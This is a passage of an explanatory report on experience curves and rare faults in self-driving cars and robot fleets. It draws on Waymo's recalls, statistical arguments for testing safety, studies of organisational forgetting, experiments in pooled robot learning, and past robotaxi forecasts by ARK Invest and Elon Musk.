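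In this case, each tenfold drop in frequency brings 4.8 times as many fault types. Each type occurs a tenth as often, so together they cause 48% as many failures as the more common group. The table shows an invented system with this pattern.

| How often each fault type occurs | Number of types | Failures per 1,000 hours at the start | After 1,000 hours | After 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
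| Once in 10 hours | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 100 hours | 48 | 479 | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 229 | 229 | 84 | 0 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1,096 | 110 | 99 | 40 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 5,248 | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Less often still | Many more | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| All types | | 1,918 | 283 | 136 |

The engineers' workload grows much faster than the benefit. Between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, the total number of faults they have fixed rises from about 400 to nearly 2,000, but the failure rate only halves.

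If every row had the same number of types, g would be 0 and each doubling of experience would halve the failure rate. As g approaches 1, the learning rate approaches 0. The average exponent of 0.34 in American weapons programmes would correspond to a g of 0.66, so the model is one possible explanation for Duane's law.

However, the model is unreliable for the distant future because g describes faults that mostly haven't happened yet. A fleet with a million hours of records has almost no information about how many fault types occur once in 100 million hours. There may be few, in which case progress will speed up, or far more than the curve implies, in which case it will slow down.

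### Evidence for a long tail

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM used the service records of several of the company's products to estimate how often each software defect would affect a single customer. About a third of the defects were so rare that a customer would encounter each one only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a thousand of them would therefore spare that customer about one failure every five years.

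Most of the benefit came from removing a few common defects, which customers found early. Fixes also sometimes introduced new errors. Adams concluded that once a program had seen hundreds of months of use, the typical customer should usually install a fix only after the defect had caused trouble. IBM saw these defects much more often than any one customer did. With 10,000 customers, a defect that affects each of them once in 5,000 years turns up about twice a year. A robot company would be in the same position, since a large fleet can reveal a rare fault quickly even though fixing it barely changes how often any one robot fails.

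Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the real world produces enough different kinds of surprise, developers of self-driving cars may never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

Two hypothetical cars each meet one dangerous surprise every million miles on average. The first can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once in 100 million miles. After 100 million miles, its engineers will have seen about 63 of them, and fixing those removes 63% of the danger. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each once in 100 billion miles. It also has about 100 surprises over that distance, but nearly all are different, and fixing every one removes only 0.1% of the danger. The two cars would have almost the same safety record up to that point. Engineers could tell them apart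 mainly because the first car's surprises had started to repeat.

Koopman's argument shows that a ceiling is possible, but not that real roads have one. He proposes that a car should detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation and have a safe way to respond, since its developers cannot prepare it for every surprise.

### Learning from failures and proving safety

A company can learn from a fault the first time it happens. To prove that fatal faults are rare, it needs a very long record with few or no deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how long in a 2016 report for RAND. American drivers had 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car has a true fatality rate of R per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−R·n). Setting that chance to 5% gives 95% confidence:

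n = ln(20) / R ≈ 3 / R = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries gives only about 4 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are close to the required 275 million, but they were not free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in the Phoenix area, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The calculation ignores fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national fatality rate is also a rough benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets.

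Showing that a self-driving car is better than human drivers takes much longer than showing it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND's method requires 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Over that distance, there would be about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 43 with the better car, which is roughly the smallest difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

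Aerospace engineers had faced this problem long before. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, that Kalra and Paddock did not cite Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who had published almost 25 years earlier. A common aerospace target for the most critical systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

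Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* replied that nobody launches a car with no prior evidence that it is safe, so the miles should be judged by how much they add to that evidence. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a car is either ten times safer than a human driver or twice as dangerous, and that earlier testing makes the safer option 90% likely. About 36 million miles without a death would raise that to 95%. If the two options started out equally likely, reaching 95% would take about 142 million miles. This approach greatly reduces the miles needed, but the number depends heavily on how much one trusts the developer's earlier testing.

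Software updates complicate both calculations. The 275-million-mile figure applies to one unchanging driver, but a company that learns from deployment keeps changing its software. Strictly, each update could restart the count. Most updates probably leave most of the driving unchanged, but some create new dangers.

### A school-bus fault that arrived in an update

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had retracted. In its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to its 20 August software release.

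The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Neither part was unreasonable on its own, but the release turned a harmless feature into a new fault, which simple models of faults don't cover.

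Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Its fleet drove about 24 million miles in the weeks when those citations occurred, or roughly 2 million miles per citation. A million-mile test drive would more likely than not have finished without one.

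Waymo's fix did not end the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that Austin's school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that cannot explain what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026.

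That morning an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Passing a stopped school bus therefore had at least two causes, and the November update could not have removed the second, the assistant's wrong answer.

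On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was examining happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period and police do not see every violation.

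### New roads, new faults

Waymo began offering freeway rides to customers in Phoenix at the end of 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone there, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and confirmed that week that it had paused the service.

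Waymo's recall notice for 3,871 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes. The software sometimes put avoiding another hazard ahead of staying out of a construction zone, and it sometimes failed to recognise the zone. Waymo started updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. It resumed freeway rides for Phoenix customers on 29 July, after software upgrades, simulation and testing, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

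On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country and filed a second recall over closed lanes before it had finished a fix.

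These failures were very rare. Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The recall notice lists 13 incidents over 38 days, or about one failure in every 29,000 encounters. But the 10,000 seems to include ordinary streets, so the failure rate on freeways was probably much higher. Waymo does not publish how many freeway construction zones its cars pass, so it is also impossible to say how much the June update helped.

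The 13 incidents happened on only three days, because several cars entered the same closure before anyone could intervene, so they provided perhaps three separate lessons. Those lessons also differed, since the Phoenix cars drove past ramp closure signs, while the Bay Area cars moved into closed lanes from the lane next to them. Construction zones therefore involve several faults that appear one at a time, rather than the single fault that engineers can remove once in a simple model.

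Expanding to new roads can cancel out years of learning. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles on city streets with a learning rate of 20%, and that it starts at the beginning of the same curve on freeways, with nothing carried over. After its first million freeway miles, its failure rate there will be about 4.4 times its rate on city streets. If a tenth of its driving is now on freeways, its average failure rate rises by about a third. The fleet would have to multiply its total miles by about 2.5 to offset that through experience alone. In reality, much of what the software has learned on streets will carry over, so the setback should be smaller.

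A company can also lower its failure rate by restricting where and when its robots operate. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and times where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records this as a temporary remedy for 3,791 vehicles while Waymo developed a permanent one. Such a restriction makes the cars safer immediately without teaching the software to handle floods.

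### Saving only the surprising moments

Developers can search for rare events by having cars save a recording only when something unusual happens, such as hard braking, a driver taking over, or two parts of the software detecting different things ahead. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, said in 2021 that the company used more than 200 triggers like these. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about 60 times in Tesla's first 6 billion supervised miles, and triggers might pick out those few minutes from millions of hours of ordinary driving.

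Saving only the events that a trigger flags greatly reduces the cost of storing, labelling and training on the data. It fits NVIDIA's finding that thousands more hours of mostly ordinary driving added little. But the event still has to happen, and a trigger has to catch it. A car that confidently drives into a closed lane may not brake, hesitate or do anything else that its software would flag as unusual.

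Henry Liu and Shuo Feng explain why selecting data matters so much in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events are so infrequent that most driving data contain almost no information about them, so a neural network trained on random samples gets a very noisy signal about how to handle them. If an event happens once in 100 million miles, a million random one-mile recordings have only a 1% chance of including it. Collecting more random recordings helps, but the number needed doubles each time the event's frequency halves.

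### Simulation and near misses

In a simulator, engineers can make rare events more common. For *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then corrected the results for how unlikely that behaviour is on real roads. It takes roughly 10 billion miles of ordinary driving to estimate, to within about 10%, the rate of an event that happens once every 100 million miles. If the simulator makes the event 1,000 times more common and counts each occurrence as a thousandth of an event, about 10 million simulated miles could be enough. Feng and colleagues reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

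The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how often people really behave that way, and the simulator can produce only situations that its builders or models allow for. Some companies therefore build software to search for weaknesses. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, says its BreakPoint tool hunts for unusual cases that could lead to collisions, but its description gives no figures for how many it finds or misses. Problems can also remain after testing. Waymo's school-bus update passed the company's validation, and its June freeway update followed simulation and testing, yet incidents of both kinds continued.

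Near misses also let a fleet learn from fewer miles because they are far more common than crashes. If a fleet has 1,000 close calls for every serious crash, it can detect a change in its driving from a small fraction of the miles that crash data would require. Waymo's freeway incidents support this idea. None of the events behind the closed-lane recalls caused a reported injury, so the crash record would not have revealed the problem. The cars' entries into closed lanes did, and regulators and Waymo were able to act before any injuries were reported.

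Near misses are a less reliable way to estimate expected deaths, because the ratio of near misses to deaths comes from human drivers, who make different mistakes than self-driving cars do. A car that brakes perfectly in ordinary traffic may have very few near misses and still mishandle a rare emergency, as Cruise's car did when it dragged a pedestrian.

### General models

The most ambitious reply is that a sufficiently general model will not need to see each rare event. Someone who has never seen a mattress on a motorway still knows to avoid it. A neural network trained on huge amounts of text, images and video might make similar inferences, in which case one lesson would remove many related faults.

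In the rare-fault model, if each lesson covers ten related fault types instead of one, the fleet encounters each family of faults ten times sooner. Its failure rate then matches that of an ordinary fleet with ten times its experience. If g is 0.68, this cuts failures by about half, but each further doubling of experience still cuts them by only 20%. The curve becomes steeper only if lessons cover more related types as faults get rarer, and nobody has measured whether they do.

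The evidence so far is mixed on how well learning carries over to unfamiliar conditions. Much of what Waymo's cars had learned seems to have carried over to Atlanta, but the Teach and Grow robot system failed its benchmark tasks far more often in unfamiliar conditions. A stronger test would remove whole categories of event from the training data, such as all encounters with emergency vehicles, and measure how well the model handles them.

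Until models can do this reliably, companies will need people to help when they fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero" but says the industry needs to get serious about how well it works. Waymo's remedy for the freeway recall included more remote help for cars that enter construction zones. But remote helpers can also make mistakes, as the wrong answer in Austin shows, and a car can ask for help only if its software detects that something is wrong. Some of the cars that drove between the cones in May may not have recognised the construction zone.

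## Does a fleet that shares one model learn faster than a human organisation?

When one robot in a fleet fails in a new way, engineers can correct the shared model and send the correction to every machine. A firm that depends on people has to spread each lesson through training, manuals and conversation, and can lose it when employees leave. Fleet learning, which means training one shared model on the experience of many machines, should therefore spread and preserve lessons better than a human organisation does. But this advantage lowers the failure rate by less than the size of a fleet might suggest, and in some ways a fleet learns more slowly than a person.

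### How much firms forget

Economists who study forgetting replace cumulative production, which can only rise, with a stock of experience, E, that loses a fixed share δ (delta) every month:

E this month = (1 − δ) × E last month + this month's output

If output is constant, E levels off at monthly output ÷ δ, where each month's output only replaces what fades. A firm that forgets 4% a month never has more than 25 months' worth of experience, so its costs eventually stop falling. At 20% a month, the limit is five months' worth.

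*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated δ for American shipyards in the Second World War. It concluded that knowledge faded by 15–25% a month, according to a summary by the complexity researcher César Hidalgo in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep 3–14% of its experience.

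Thompson's archive data had already reduced the estimates of how much these yards learned. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) also found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates, rates that "may well be zero". His records let him control for the mix of ships, because a yard that switches to a harder ship needs more labour even if nobody has forgotten anything. Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates at 3–6% a month, so a yard would lose half its knowledge in about one to two years.

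In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's TriStar, an airliner that had a negative learning rate. Lockheed's output fell from about 40 planes in 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978, and each plane then took more labour to build. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month.

| Estimate | Lost per month | Left after a year without production | Labour per unit on restarting, at a 20% learning rate |
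|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% | 3–14% | 1.9 to 3 times as much |
| Shipyards, Thompson | 0–6% | 48–100% | Up to 1.3 times as much |
| TriStar, Benkard | 4% | 61% | 1.2 times as much |

Even the lower estimates of forgetting may include other effects. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had analysed costs for the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas, asked whether people really forget when an assembly line slows down or whether something else disrupts the work. For instance, a line that builds fewer planes may keep nearly as many supervisors and inspectors, which raises the labour per plane.

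A neural network doesn't lose its skills when its owner lays off staff or leaves it idle for a year, but the data behind it can go out of date when customers change their products or engineers fit new grippers or move a camera. If 4% of a fleet's recordings become irrelevant every month, its useful experience is limited to 25 months' worth of operation, the same as Lockheed's.

### How lessons spread between people

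Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. Ten franchisees of the same corporation owned the stores. The cost of making a pizza fell as stores gained experience, though the knowledge faded quickly. Lessons passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners.

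Shipyards also shared little of what they learned. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that yards that opened later started out more productive, but that once a yard was building ships, it gained nothing from other yards' experience. Chip makers learned more from each other. A firm learned about 30% as much from each chip a rival made as from each chip it made itself. In the car plant, the second shift benefited from the first shift's improvements because managers had built them into the production line.

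The chip makers' fraction helps compare a fleet with a human organisation. Suppose 1,000 sites each have the same amount of experience and a learning rate of 20%. If 0.3 of every other site's experience carries over, each site has 301 times as much experience as it would alone, and its failure rate is 16% of what it would otherwise be. With perfect sharing, which a common model can approach, each site has 1,000 times as much experience, and its failure rate falls to 11% of what it would be alone.

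The fleet therefore has about a third fewer failures than an organisation that shares what it learns as imperfectly as the chip makers did. It has a much greater advantage over an organisation whose sites share nothing, like pizza stores with different owners.

### What pooling does to the curve

Suppose that each robot works 5,000 hours a year, that a robot learning alone fails on 10 of every 100 attempts after its first year, and that the failure rate falls by 20% each time total hours of experience double. The table compares that robot with a fleet of 1,000 that pools its experience.

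| Time in service | One robot: hours | One robot: failures per 100 attempts | 1,000 robots: hours | 1,000 robots: failures per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5,000 | 10 | 5 million | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 10,000 | 8 | 10 million | 0.88 |
| 4 years | 20,000 | 6.4 | 20 million | 0.70 |
| 8 years | 40,000 | 5.1 | 40 million | 0.56 |

Pooling experience puts the fleet far ahead on the same curve. The fleet logs a year of one robot's experience in its first five hours of work, and a single robot would need 1,000 years to log as much as the fleet does in one. But both cut their failure rate by 20% each time their age doubles, so the fleet's lead stays at ten doublings of experience and its failure rate stays at about a ninth of the single robot's.

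Pooling saves time, but it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes needed to reach a given failure rate. On this curve, the 1,000 robots make as many mistakes in their first year as the single robot would in 1,000 years, and customers face all of them in that year. Each extra robot also lowers the failure rate by less than the one before. The 1,001st raises the fleet's experience by 0.1%, which cuts the failure rate by about 0.03%.

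The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that the curve itself could become steeper if each new robot also worked in a new kind of place. But a company could get some of this benefit by moving its existing robots to new kinds of places.

### From a failure to an update

The fleet in the table learns immediately from every hour, but in practice each lesson has to pass through every step of the deployment loop before it reaches the robots.

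1. Each robot logs its camera images, its movements, the software version and the result of each attempt.
2. Software on the robot picks out the recordings worth uploading.
3. People or other models label the recordings, for example by marking where an attempt went wrong.
4. Engineers train a new version of the model on the new recordings mixed with old ones.
5. They test it on the failures they wanted to fix and on the tasks the old version could already do.
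6. They install it on a few robots, watch for problems and then send it to the rest.

Uploading everything a robot records is rarely practical. A robot with three cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second would record about 95 gigabytes in a 14-hour day, which would take more than ten hours to upload over a 20-megabit connection.

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to automate it. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on more than 4,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects. It compares two camera images and scores how much closer the second is to the finished task. It also judges when the task is complete. Given one example to refer to, the model scored an unfamiliar set of videos, and the agreement between its scores and the order of events was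 0.89 out of 1 for successful attempts and 0.44 for failed ones. It can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one, but some labels will be wrong.

Technical faults can also waste experience. Zhai and colleagues used one program to run their model on the robots and another to train it, and the two programs calculated different probabilities that the model would choose each action. If the team had not recalculated the probabilities, about 60% of the practice data would have been useless.

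Testing takes longer as the robot learns more tasks. Demonstrating a 99% success rate on one task takes about 300 attempts without a failure, so checking 700 tasks takes about 210,000. If 50 test robots each made one attempt a minute and ran nonstop, they would need about three days. The company has to repeat this for every version of the model.

Trial releases are also slow to reveal rare faults. Ten robots log about 960 hours in a week, so they have a 9% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours. After a full release, the 1,000 robots would encounter the same fault about ten times in a week.

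Tesla typically sends out new driving software every few weeks or months. Waymo's recalls show how long a specific fix can take. Waymo started sending out its school-bus fix 44 days after the September 2025 incident and finished 12 days later. It started its first freeway update 29 days after the Bay Area incidents of May 2026.

The time it takes to remove a fault is roughly the wait until it first appears plus the time needed to fix it, and adding robots shortens only the wait. If each robot works 5,000 hours a year, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would take two years on average to appear on a single robot, but less than a day to appear in a fleet of 1,000. If the fix takes a month, the fault will recur about 42 times in the large fleet before it is removed. With 24 robots, the wait is about a month, so a larger fleet can at most halve the total time. A very large fleet mainly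 speeds up the discovery of much rarer faults, such as those that occur once in 10 million hours.

People learn from a single mistake much sooner than a fleet that shares one model. A worker who drops a tray will probably carry the next one differently, but a robot in the fleet will keep carrying trays the same way until the next release. The worker's lesson helps nobody else at first, but regular meetings like those at the car plant can turn it into a change for the whole line.

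Using one model can also reduce the number of ideas a company tries. In Muth's search model, progress depends on the number of attempts at improvement, and a company that releases one version a month makes 12 attempts a year whether it has ten robots or 10,000. Each of the 36 pizza stores, by contrast, could try a change of its own. A robot company can test several versions at once on different groups of robots, but it then gets less evidence about each one.

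### Experiments with several robots

In the best-known early experiment, Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick objects out of bins for two months (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*). The arms made about 800,000 attempts in roughly 3,000 robot-hours, and all their data trained one network to predict from camera images whether a grasp would work. The arms failed on about 18% of grasps when they used the network to correct their movements continuously, compared with 34% when they planned each grasp once and carried it out without further camera feedback.

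The arms' cameras sat at slightly different angles and their grippers wore down differently, so the network had to handle some variation between machines. The experiment showed that pooling was practical, but it did not measure how much time pooling saved, because it compared control methods and not fleets of different sizes.

Zhai and colleagues varied the number of robots sharing one model. They first trained the model on nearly 100 recordings of a person steering a robot arm. The robots then practised picking up a bowl and putting it down elsewhere, while the model trained on their attempts. The researchers counted how many attempts each robot needed before the success rate reached 80%.

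| Robots | Attempts per robot | Total attempts | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar to the figure for 4 robots | About 150 | About an hour |
| 2 | 325 | 650 | About two hours |
| 4 | 147 | 588 | About an hour |
| 8 | 64 | 512 | 25 minutes |

Each robot needed about a fifth as many attempts when the fleet grew from two robots to eight. Most of this fall comes from dividing the work, although Zhai and colleagues describe it as a scaling law. If attempts were equally useful whichever robot made them, the total would stay at 650, and eight robots would need 81 each. They needed 64 each, so the total fell by 21%.

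That further gain may be real, since more robots provide more varied practice, but it could also be chance. The team measured success rates over ten trials, and a robot with a true success rate of 65% would succeed in at least eight of ten trials about a quarter of the time.

The single robot did better than two robots because it practised in front of one unchanging background, while robots at different stations gave the model several backgrounds to learn. Eight robots used more than three times as many attempts in total as the single robot, but reached 80% only a little over twice as fast. The comparison may favour the single robot, because its model might have done badly at another robot's table. Testing every model at every table would be fairer.

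Some robots mastered the task while others still struggled, so the researchers trained the model more often on data from the slower learners. A company could do the same for the customer sites where its robots perform worst, but the model would then train somewhat less on data from its best sites.

### When pooled experience counts for less

A thousand robots rarely have a thousand times as much to learn from as one. Statisticians have a formula for the information in N overlapping measurements:

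effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. If it is only 0.1, 1,000 robots count as about 10, and no fleet can count as more than 10. The formula was made for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to learning, but it shows how quickly overlap can cancel the benefit of adding robots. At a learning rate of 20%, a fleet that counts as 10 robots has 48% of the failures of a single robot, compared with 11% for one that counts as 1,000.

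Differences between sites cause the opposite problem. In a separate test by Zhai and colleagues, a model that succeeded on 75% of attempts across five tasks succeeded on 63% at two other workbenches, and on 57% under flashing coloured lights. Moving to the new workbenches raised its failures from 25 to 37 per 100 attempts. At a learning rate of 20%, a fleet would need 3.4 times as much experience to bring failures back down to 25.

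Robots with different bodies can learn from each other to some extent. In the Open X-Embodiment project of 2023, 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. For laboratories with little data, the shared model's success rate was on average 50% higher than that of the methods they had developed for their own robots. For robots with a lot of data, the shared model did no better than a model of the same size trained only on that robot's data, and only a much larger model benefited from the pooling.

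Each update can also make the robots forget old skills, which Zhai and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of training on several tasks at once. Suppose an update cuts one task's failure rate from 5% to 2% but raises the rates of 99 others by 0.1 percentage points each. If the robots do every task equally often, total failures rise. Testing each task 300 times would almost certainly miss these increases, because that is far too few attempts to detect a change of 0.1 points. Training on old recordings along with new ones reduces forgetting but takes longer as the collection grows.

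Some customers will refuse to let recordings leave their homes or factories. At a learning rate of 20%, if only 30% of robot-hours are available for training, the failure rate is about 47% higher than if all of them were. The loss is greater if the customers who refuse, such as hospitals, have the most unusual conditions. A company can train at the customer's site and send back only the changes to the model, but then its engineers can't watch the failures.

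Competing companies have the same reason as the pizza franchisees to keep lessons to themselves, and probably a stronger one. If ten equal firms divide an industry's robot-hours and share nothing, each has about twice the failure rate of a single pooled fleet. If they learn from each other as much as chip makers did, each firm's rate is about 1.4 times that of the pooled fleet. Recall notices are one way for lessons to spread, because a company has to describe its fault publicly and its rivals can check their own machines for it.

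### One fault on every machine

A shared model spreads mistakes as efficiently as lessons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every new version has a 1% chance of a serious fault. If 1,000 robots each ran separately developed software, about 10 would have a fault after each round of updates. If they shared one model, there would be a 99% chance that none had a fault and a 1% chance that all 1,000 did. The average number of faulty robots is the same, but a customer who can cope with one broken robot may not be able to cope with all of them failing at once.

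Waymo's August 2025 software release gave every car in its fleet the same fault in handling school buses. The cars received about one citation every 2 million miles, so a single car with that fault, driving 50,000 miles a year, would have averaged one every 40 years. Because the fleet was large, a very rare mistake became a public problem within weeks, but Waymo's engineers also had enough cases to find the cause.

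Machines can also fail together without a faulty update. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation blacked out a large part of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

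Asking for help is a sensible rule for one confused car, but it works badly when every car asks the same small group of human assistants at once. Suppose the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and normally get 50. If a blackout triples the requests, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after ten minutes each new request waits five minutes for an answer. A trial release to a few cars would not reveal this problem, because they would not send enough requests to create a queue.

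## How have Wright's law forecasts of robotaxis and general robots fared?

Investors and company executives have forecast the arrival of robotaxis and cheap robots for about a decade, often citing Wright's law, and some of their dates have now passed. Many of the forecasts with dates and numbers come from ARK Invest, an American fund manager that held more than $1 billion of Tesla shares in 2023 (Electrek, 2023). In 2024 ARK forecast a Tesla share price of $2,600 for 2029. Switzer, an Australian investment site, reported in 2026 that ARK had kept this target. ARK valued the shares at only about $350 if robotaxis never arrived, Fortune (2024) reported, but it excluded that possibility from even its pessimistic case of $2,000.

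### Launch dates for robotaxis

In 2017 ARK expected robotaxis to be available to the public by 2019. Keeney (2017), in *Mobility-As-A-Service*, started from Google's test cars, which in 2016 averaged about 5,000 miles between times a driver had to take over for safety. By her count that distance had tripled in a year. She extended the trend, slowing it slightly because she expected the remaining problems to be harder, and got 50,000 miles by 2019, roughly the distance a privately owned car travels between breakdowns.

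She plotted reliability against time, so her model was a version of Moore's law, and she took its slope from a single year's improvement. Waymo reported to California that the distance was only 13,200 miles in 2019. It grew by about 56% a year from 2016 to 2020, far more slowly than the tripling in the year she used.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, less than two years later than ARK had forecast. ARK's forecast of how much self-driving cars would be used was much less accurate. In 2018, ARK Invest restated its expectation that they would cover 0.1% of American miles by 2020, or about 3 billion miles a year. All of Waymo's rider-only miles up to June 2026 add up to 9% of that annual figure. In the second quarter of 2026, its cars covered about 0.007% of American miles.

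A shortage of vehicles does not explain the gap. In 2018 Waymo had a contract for up to 62,500 minivans and a deal for 20,000 Jaguars, and ARK assumed that about 80,000 vehicles would join the fleet. Waymo's 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles. ARK's analysts now say the biggest risk to their forecast is that few carmakers besides Tesla have promised large fleets, according to a talk published by Interactive Brokers. Waymo's record suggests that such promises are a poor guide to how many cars will be on the road.

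ARK Invest repeatedly changed its forecast of when robotaxis would launch. On an earlier page, it said robotaxi services could be available by 2017. In 2021 it gave Tesla a 50% chance of full autonomy within five years, according to Bloomberg's *Cathie Wood’s Ark Has a New Price Target for Tesla*. In 2023 it expected Tesla's service in late 2024. In June 2024 it predicted a launch within two years and called the chance of no launch within five years negligible.

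Tesla's Austin service began a year later, and by early 2026 the company had removed the human monitor from some cars. The 2024 forecast came true if a small, partly supervised service counts as a launch, but one outcome isn't enough to judge whether the 50% estimate was right.

Wright's law had little to do with the forecast launch dates for robotaxis. ARK Invest's 2023 valuation of Tesla, *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2027*, used the law to help set the profit margin on electric cars. The robotaxi launch date, the input that mattered most to the valuation, was a separate assumption with no experience curve behind it, and it ranged from the end of 2023 to 2030.

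### Musk's targets

In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla would send a software update to cars that customers already owned, and the owners could then rent them out. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so the cars existed roughly on schedule, but the software could not drive them without supervision. Five years after the target date, companies worldwide had a total of roughly 7,000 commercial robotaxis, according to Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026).

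ARK had doubted Musk's timetable in 2018, but it thought Tesla's customers gave the company a decisive advantage in data, with billions of miles compared with Waymo's millions. This forecast from cumulative experience has so far failed. Waymo offered driverless rides to the public about five years before Tesla removed its first safety monitors. ARK also noted that Waymo's simulated miles probably outnumbered Tesla's real ones, so which company had more experience depended on whether simulated miles counted.

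By early 2026 Tesla had about 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to ARK Invest's *Tesla Discloses Robotaxi Roadmap For 2026, & More* (2026). They had driven about 650,000 miles by the end of 2025. Tesla expected the fleet to double every month, and ARK concluded that the fleet would pass Waymo's roughly 3,000 vehicles in about three months. At that rate, the fleet would exceed 500,000 cars after ten months. Waymo took nearly eight years to grow from 600 vehicles to about 3,000.

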